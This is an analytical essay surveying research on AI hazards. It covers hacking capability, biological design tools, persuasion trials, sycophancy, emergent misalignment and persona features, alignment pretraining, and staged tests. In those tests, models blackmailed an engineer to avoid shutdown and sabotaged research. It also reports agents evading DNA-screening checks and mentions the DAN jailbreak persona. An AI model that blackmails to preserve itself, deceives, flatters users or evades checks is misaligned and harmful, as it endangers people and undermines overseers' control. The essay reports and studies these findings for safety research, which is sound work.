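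*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) offers a little evidence that dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge in cybersecurity than in biology. Its method marks hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. General text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities for biology, but for cybersecurity the researchers had to add 4,173 documents about harmless security topics. These topics are closer to the hazardous material, and the model would tend to refuse questions about them without the added documents.

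Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that the model could turn the flaws it found into working components of an attack and combine those into a complete one, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

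The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks. The institute now uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. An early version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. In later tests, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

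With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The networks were also small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so the results do not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two companies reaching a similar level at about the same time counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but it fits quite well with the idea that hacking skill comes with general progress in coding.

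But Anthropic's account does not prove that filtering would fail. Pretraining can include a great deal of text about security even when a model gets no special training in it. A proper test would remove that text from the pretraining data of a model with frontier coding ability and then run the model on a cyber range. None of the filtering experiments did this. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers, but they measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, and a model could predict that text poorly and still be good at finding bugs.

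If hacking skill does follow from coding ability, the only sure way to remove it is to remove the coding ability too, and with it much of what customers pay for. Anthropic instead restricted access to Mythos Preview, initially offering it to selected technology and finance companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their own software first. This kept a strong hacking tool from the general public, but it also withheld the model's other abilities.

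### Narrow tools in biology

Narrow tools largely avoid bundling across subjects, but they can still be dangerous within their own subject. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes language models from biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help people design proteins or other biological agents. He argues that language models mainly help more people do what experts can already do, while design tools mainly let experts make something worse than anything available now.

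His example of the access problem is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. One suggested reason for its failure is that its lead scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot can clear up that sort of confusion in seconds. The ceiling problem would matter more for states and other sophisticated groups. There may be a trade-off in natural pathogens between spreading easily and causing severe disease, and Sandbrink worries that design tools could eventually overcome it. He called most of these risks speculative, and the trials of novices described above show that it is hard to demonstrate even that access has widened.

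In the best-known demonstration with a narrow tool, in 2022, Urbina and colleagues took a generative model built for drug discovery and reversed one of its aims, so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts that within hours the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some already known and others new. These were only computer designs, and making any of them would have been a separate problem. Still, the case suggests that a written objective is not enough to make AI safe, because whoever controlled this system could turn a medical tool into a dangerous one with a small edit.

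Chan and colleagues describe work in which researchers used the models Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers started from a small natural phage, and laboratory tests yielded 16 viable phages. Another group found that Evo 2's successes stayed close to known sequences. Chan and colleagues add that no published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed by experiment that it works, and that such a pathogen would need many traits that a phage does not.

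Evo is called a genomic language model because it applies the methods of text prediction to DNA. It learned from genomes, so its dangers cannot come from training on human writing. Its developers also filtered Evo 2's training data to exclude viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers retrained the model on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good retraining data would protect filtered models, but that protection is weaker where scientists publish the sequences.

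Narrow tools are also hard to keep track of. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most of them are probably harmless. The analysts who made the count examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those they judged potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no relationship between a tool's usefulness for misuse and how freely available it was. A handful of companies run the leading general models and can monitor their use, but nobody can monitor the use of a thousand tools spread across universities and start-ups.

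### General agents that operate narrow tools

Many design tools are still difficult to use, which gives the public some protection. The reporter who tried AlphaFold, for example, got lost in its results. A general agent removes much of that difficulty because it can choose a tool, write the input, run the tool and explain the output. Sandbrink expected the two kinds of system to converge in this way, which would give more people access to the greater capacity for harm that design tools provide.

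Chan and colleagues collect several examples of language models helping with biology research. CRISPR-GPT, a group of language-model agents for gene editing, helped junior researchers plan experiments that worked. Claude has designed new protein binders on its own, and laboratory tests confirmed them. On ABC-Bench, a test of biological agents, every language-model agent beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at automating laboratory work. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA with the intended sequence in three validation experiments. For people who can get access to one, a robot also takes over some of the manual work that held back the novices in the Active Site trial.

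This limits what either remedy can achieve alone. A developer can filter virology out of a language model, but the model may need little virology of its own if a specialised tool contains the expertise and the tool's manual is in the prompt. Restricting society to narrow tools would not reduce the maximum harm those tools make possible, and more people would again be able to use them as soon as somebody sold a general agent that could run them.

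Sandbrink's preferred safeguard would require companies that make DNA to order to check each sequence before sending it, whichever system designed it. Many already do so voluntarily, but their checks rely heavily on resemblance to known dangerous sequences, and design tools can produce sequences that work the same way without resembling them. Evading such checks was another ABC-Bench task, and every agent again did better than the median expert.

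## Randomised experiments on persuasion and manipulation

Developers would struggle to filter persuasion out of the training data, because people argue, advertise, flatter and apologise in so much of what they write. A model that learns to predict this text also learns a good deal about what changes people's minds. Critics worry that this happens early in a model's development.

### Why persuasion might come early

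In *Persuasion Tools*, a blog post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI might become powerful at persuasion well before it became generally capable. He imagined chatbots with millions of daily users that somebody later retrains to promote an ideology, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise one side on what to say. He reasoned that persuasion doesn't require general intelligence and that language modelling seemed to be progressing faster than the rest of AI. Software could also learn from millions of conversations with similar people, and so perfect complicated tactics that no human gets enough practice to master.

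Kokotajlo labelled all this as speculation. He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, and gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. He mainly worried that people would become somewhat worse at reasoning together, and therefore worse at noticing and solving other problems.

He did not compare kinds of AI, but his argument extends easily to them. A planner or game-playing agent trained without human text could become very good at strategy while still unable to write a sentence. It would have to learn language before it could persuade anyone not to switch it off. Cicero, Meta's agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, needed a language model as well as a planner for this reason. A language model learns language first, so it can influence the public and its own overseers before it can do much else of strategic value.

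The order may matter less for misalignment than for misuse. A system that argues well but plans badly can't do much with its influence on its own, but a campaign or a fraudster can supply the plan.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest set of trials is in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The study measured the effect as the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o changed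 opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adding about 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but post-trained differently by OpenAI, differed by 3.50 points. If the trend continued, matching that gain through size alone would take about 160 times as much pretraining compute (10^(3.50/1.59)).

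The team also post-trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method increased persuasion by 2.32 points for open-weight models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 points for models that large companies had already post-trained. Training a model just to imitate the most successful conversations had no significant effect.

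The Llama result weakens the case for relying on commercial safeguards, because someone with a modest budget could build a persuasive model that no company monitors. Those safeguards may also do little against political persuasion. In the first experiment of Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, commercial models argued the assigned side in every conversation.

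Of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. The advantage of using facts may depend on the model. When Chen, Kalla and Le tried the same prompt, it slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's effect but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 points to 12.7.

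Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the facts-and-evidence prompt, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also more persuasive than its predecessor and about 13 percentage points less accurate.

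The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. Telling a large Llama model to fabricate information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. This suggests that a developer could improve accuracy without losing much persuasive power, which is a little reassuring. But a campaign that cares only about persuading people would have no reason to do so.

### Personal information

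Many people fear that a model will tailor its arguments to what it knows about each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) is often cited as evidence for this. It describes a trial in which 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic demographic information about the participant they were debating.

With that information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without it. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that were not tied (1.812/2.812). Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher, which was not a statistically significant difference.

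The trial shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat people without it, but not that the information was the reason. The original paper reported the apparent effect of personalisation, the gap between 81.2% and 21.9%, as significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct value as 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

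The *Levers* experiments were much larger and found that personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. This counts against the part of Kokotajlo's forecast about tailoring arguments to the individual, but learning from a huge number of conversations did help, as he expected.

### Contests with expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, although results varied a lot between the earlier studies it covered. Most of the human persuaders in those studies were not experts with a strong incentive to win.

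*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a June 2026 preprint that has since been revised, reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI models with expert human persuaders. Software matched each of 6,923 people with a human persuader, a model that tried to persuade them or, in the control group, a model that discussed something non-political. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. In the first three experiments, the persuaders discussed one of ten British policy questions.

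The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A second group was the top performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, and a third was professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in points out of 100.

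| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After about eight hours, they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

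Most of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

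This makes the result easier to explain, and perhaps less general. The AI did not need special insight into the people it was talking to. The set-up also put the humans at a disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, and canvassers normally work by voice. But someone running a text campaign has no reason to slow a model down, so the advantage would carry over there.

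Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the other person felt lied to (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Kokotajlo had thought it unlikely that truth would win if every side had good persuasion tools. In these results, truth had no apparent advantage within a single conversation.

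The dates give some support to the argument that persuasive ability arrives before other dangerous skills. Models were beating elite debaters by late 2025, months before Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. But the lead was short, and the models of late 2025 could already do hours of useful software work.

### From opinions to actions

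People give up nothing by agreeing with a statement, so a change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour. In the fourth experiment against experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

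Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. How much a version of the AI changed opinions did not significantly correlate with how many signatures it won (r = 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for winning signatures, although it still increased them.

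The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effect on opinions among those who did not. A tool that gets supporters to act could matter a great deal in politics without changing anyone's mind. Trials that measure only opinions are therefore a poor guide to which systems most affect behaviour.

### Attention outside the laboratory

All these participants were paid. Outside a survey, most people would not spend ten minutes discussing the minimum wage with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates receiving a message from accepting it. The trials measure only p, the fraction of participants whose minds the conversation changes. The fraction persuaded among everyone contacted is q × p, where q is the fraction who will hold the conversation.

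In their own experiments, chatbots using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign videos. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter, including getting the voter's attention, would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning. However, they judged that campaigns could expand ordinary advertising much more easily than chatbot persuasion, and concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy.

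Part of that conclusion is now out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le found that models released by mid-2025 raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If attracting an audience costs the same as before, a chatbot that is 1.5 times as persuasive cuts the cost per persuaded voter by a third. The shortage of attention may also ease, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and a chatbot company that wanted to influence its users would not need to attract an audience. However, none of these trials tested a model that slipped persuasion into its help with ordinary tasks.

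Effects also fade. In the *Levers* trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A September 2026 follow-up to the contests with experts surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Claude's effect on donations had also disappeared when people received another £1 to divide. The follow-up was not preregistered.

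A change of two points could still decide a close election, and the effect of a conversation the day before a vote has no time to fade. Slower changes in what a society believes depend largely on whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, which nobody has yet tested over months.

### The same skill against false beliefs

Persuasion can also do good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against it using evidence specific to their case. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Few human debunkers know enough about every theory to answer each believer's particular points, so broad training on text was an advantage here.

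The result contradicts the claim that persuasive AI can only make people's beliefs worse. It doesn't show that defenders will win. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others in which models effectively persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Defenders could use models to answer false rumours or to help a small charity compete with a rich one. But they have as much trouble getting people's attention as everyone else, and people who distrust the authorities may be the least willing to talk to an official chatbot.

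### Influence that nobody intended

In the trials above, somebody told the model to persuade. A model can also influence people through sycophancy, which is agreeing with users or flattering them even when that makes its answers less accurate. Training on people's approval can produce sycophancy without anyone asking for it.

In RL from human feedback, the usual reward model gives each answer a score r, fitted so that

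P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A flatters the user, answer B does not, and they are otherwise equally good. If raters choose A 55% of the time, the scores differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. RL makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.20/β). With an illustrative β of 0.05, the raters' 55% preference would take a model from flattering half the time to flattering about 98% of the time.

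*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found evidence for this process. The five assistants it tested often gave up correct answers when a user challenged them. In a set of human preference data, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters would prefer. But some sycophancy was present before RL began, so imitation of human text probably contributes too.

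On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations and small-scale trials with users looked good. The trials were a weak safeguard against sycophancy, since they also measured users' approval.

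In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised experiments, with 1,604 participants, on interpersonal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

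Sycophancy is therefore only partly a product of text training. Any system that learns from approval or engagement is at risk of it, including social media recommender systems. AlphaZero avoids the problem because the rules of chess determine who won, and RL with verifiable rewards gives language models some of the same protection on maths and code. Advice about a quarrel has no such check, so developers have to rely on someone's judgement of the answer.

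### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks that could delay a release. In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. It rated its o1 model "medium risk" for persuasion under that framework, but Chen and colleagues object that the rating relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were. Such impressions rarely match how much a message changes people's opinions.

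OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, and said it would deal with the risk through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy had left persuasion out on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough yet.

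All three decisions came before the trials against debaters and canvassers. Those trials make it harder to say that models are no more persuasive than skilled people, but they don't show where a threshold should be. A developer can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but it is much harder to estimate the harm from a 13-point change of opinion in a paid survey, because that depends on how many people talk to the model, how often, and who chose what it argues for.

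## Training-data experiments on what models absorb from human writing

Models may pick up people's aims from human text, including the wish to survive, deceive and gain power. This is a more serious worry than sycophancy.

### The imitation argument

Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes language-model training in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* as imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy the behaviour of another intelligent system. He points out that people choose their words to achieve something, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading somebody to marry them. A multilingual model learns a separate mode for each language even when the training data mixes them up. Russell expects models to learn a mode for each aim too, which something in a conversation can then activate.

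Stuart Russell's example is "Sydney", the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a New York Times journalist at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The journalist tried to change the subject to garden rakes, but the chatbot kept returning to its love for him. Russell's *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a Senate forum that December, adds that models "may absorb all-too-human goals" and that nobody can tell what those goals are.

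*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which considers Scientist AI as a possibly safer path, extends the argument to self-preservation and power-seeking. It warns that these aims would be more dangerous in a system that can act faster and on a larger scale than the people it learned from.

It also calls these aims "convergent instrumental" goals, meaning that they help with almost any other goal. This makes their origin hard to establish. A model that resists being switched off may have copied the behaviour from people, or it may have worked out that it can't finish its task if it is off. A capable planner with no training on human writing could reach the same conclusion.

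In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, and reject them all. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a faithful imitator probably wouldn't either. This is a reasonable point about pure imitation, but companies now add so much RL that the models they sell are no longer pure imitators.

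The danger is also somewhat limited on Russell's own account, because a model's modes need not be consistent. It might try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. An aim that lasts for one conversation is a poor basis for a long-term plot, though less so when an agent works for days and keeps notes.

### Inferring who is writing

A base model has to work out what kind of author it is imitating, because a nurse and a fraudster would continue the same email differently. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, describe the result of pretraining as a "mixture of personas" made up of everyone who contributed to the text. An ideal predictor would calculate

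P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) · P(next | a, text)

where a is a possible author. The first term is the probability that this author wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that this author would write the next token. As the text gets longer, Bayes' rule updates the first term.

A toy example shows how quickly this can change. Suppose 1% of possible authors are malicious, and the text contains something that a malicious author is 50 times as likely to write. The probability that the author is malicious becomes

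(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99) ≈ 34%

A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to about 96%. If post-training had first reduced the 1% to 0.01%, one clue would raise it to only 0.5%, but two would raise it to 20%. These numbers are invented, and a real network only approximates this calculation, but the example shows how a model could behave well in most conversations and badly in a few that contain several suspicious details.

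If developers train a model on thousands of examples that a malicious author would be likely to write, the training reduces prediction error by making the model treat malicious authors as more probable in general. The model may then behave maliciously in situations the examples didn't cover.

### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

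Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

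The correct answers make a good control because they have the same subject and format as the wrong ones. Models trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect.

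The effect can be large. Wang and colleagues cite another group that got a 14-billion-parameter model to give misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

Training on bad examples must do more to a model than remove its habit of refusing harmful requests. To test whether it simply undoes safety training and exposes whatever lies underneath, Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse such requests. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7% for misalignment, all of it in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did.

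In another experiment, the researchers used RL to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. A reward is a number, so it contains far less information than thousands of written examples of bad behaviour. The resulting models still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that they already had some representation of general malice that training could strengthen. Some mentioned other characters in their chain of thought, including a "bad boy" persona and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character users invented to get round ChatGPT's rules.

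Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied a lot from question to question. They could partly predict a model's score on a question from its internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, which fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing tendencies. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes the effect in Qwen2.5 models as dependent on the training method. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust, using models trained on bad, then good, then bad financial advice, or on good, then bad, then good.

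### Persona features inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the model's pretraining data. Of its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the model was trained on bad examples. They then added each of these to the model's activity to see whether it changed the model's behaviour, and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

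The most powerful feature, which the team named "toxic persona", responds to pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature was also an early warning sign, because its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the 44 questions revealed any misalignment.

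This is the best evidence that emergent misalignment draws on human writing. The feature responds to villains in ordinary text, and changing its strength changes the behaviour. But the experiment can't show that a model trained without those villains would have stayed well behaved, because training might have produced the same behaviour in another way. The researchers also knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, which made the feature easier to find.

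Reversing the effect took very little training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the original behavior partly persisted even after the broader misalignment had nearly disappeared.

A model that has learned from text to associate bad code with bad character can go wrong in many areas after being trained to write bad code, but a small amount of good data can also improve its behaviour in many areas. An agent trained without text might confine a bad habit to the task where it learned it, but training it to behave well on one task might then do little to improve its behaviour on others.

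### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to test whether text causes a behaviour is to change the text and train again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with material about AI, which includes films about murderous computers and technical papers about deceptive ones. A model trained on such material may learn to predict that AIs behave badly, and then behave badly itself when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

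One experiment compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model used ordinary web text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The remaining two used ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The invented documents were written as news articles, research papers, stories and film summaries.

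The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' specification or the model's own values. One group of questions came from articles and a second came from textbooks. The researchers invented documents covering situations from the first group but not the second. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before post-training.

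| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of good AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices on both groups of questions, so ordinary writing about AI seems to influence how these models answer. Adding bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

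With two options, a model choosing at random would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is close to that, so it may reflect confusion more than a leaning towards bad behaviour, and the 51% doesn't show that the model had learned to prefer the bad option. The drop to 9% is easier to interpret, because a model would have to consistently recognise and choose the good option to score that far below 50%.

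Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9%. The model that had read extra stories of bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training.

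These results complicate the case for censoring stories about dangerous AI. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered the bad option and rejected it, so the model learned about both the option and the reason to reject it. A model trained on no text about AI had fewer examples to learn from.

Tice and colleagues' results also count against one part of Aydin and colleagues' proposal. Aydin and colleagues compare current post-training to "lipstick on a pig" and want developers to teach values from the first token, by rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single narrator. For *Moby Dick*, the narrator would begin by saying that it was reading the book today. They didn't test the idea. Tice and colleagues found that a post-trained model chose badly 15.2% of the time when good examples were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, and 13.2% of the time when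 the examples ran throughout. Starting early had a small advantage at most, and adding examples late is much cheaper.

Good examples lowered the models' average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. They also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, possibly because the toxic persona feature responds to unpleasant characters of all kinds, so better stories about AI would leave most of its sources unchanged. Tice and colleagues tested only small models, using multiple-choice questions. They could not afford to repeat the training runs, and they did not test whether the benefit persists after RL with verifiable rewards.

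### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Larger models have shown self-preserving behaviour in staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, including blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In one version, an agent with the goal of serving American interests reads company emails showing that an employee, Kyle, is having an affair and is about to shut the agent down permanently.

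*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The reasoning was that a shutdown would end the model's ability to serve American interests, so it should use the affair to stop Kyle. The model treated survival as a means to its assigned goal, as an instrumental account would predict, but it may have learned from fiction that a compromising secret makes a good threat.

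The scenarios were artificial. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that researchers removed the ethical options, or set the goals to push the model towards a particular behaviour, and that Anthropic has not seen this kind of blackmail in real use. The tests show that a model can behave this way under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail: training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded it, it had spread from another part of post-training, or safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. They suggest that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as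 the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might.

In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much less when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used a random name, though it still misbehaved quite often as "Claude". The difference is evidence for persona inference, since post-training had linked good behaviour to the character called Claude.

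They also trained base models on invented stories about well-behaved AI. The stories did not involve blackmail, and many described difficult but ordinary conversations with users. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

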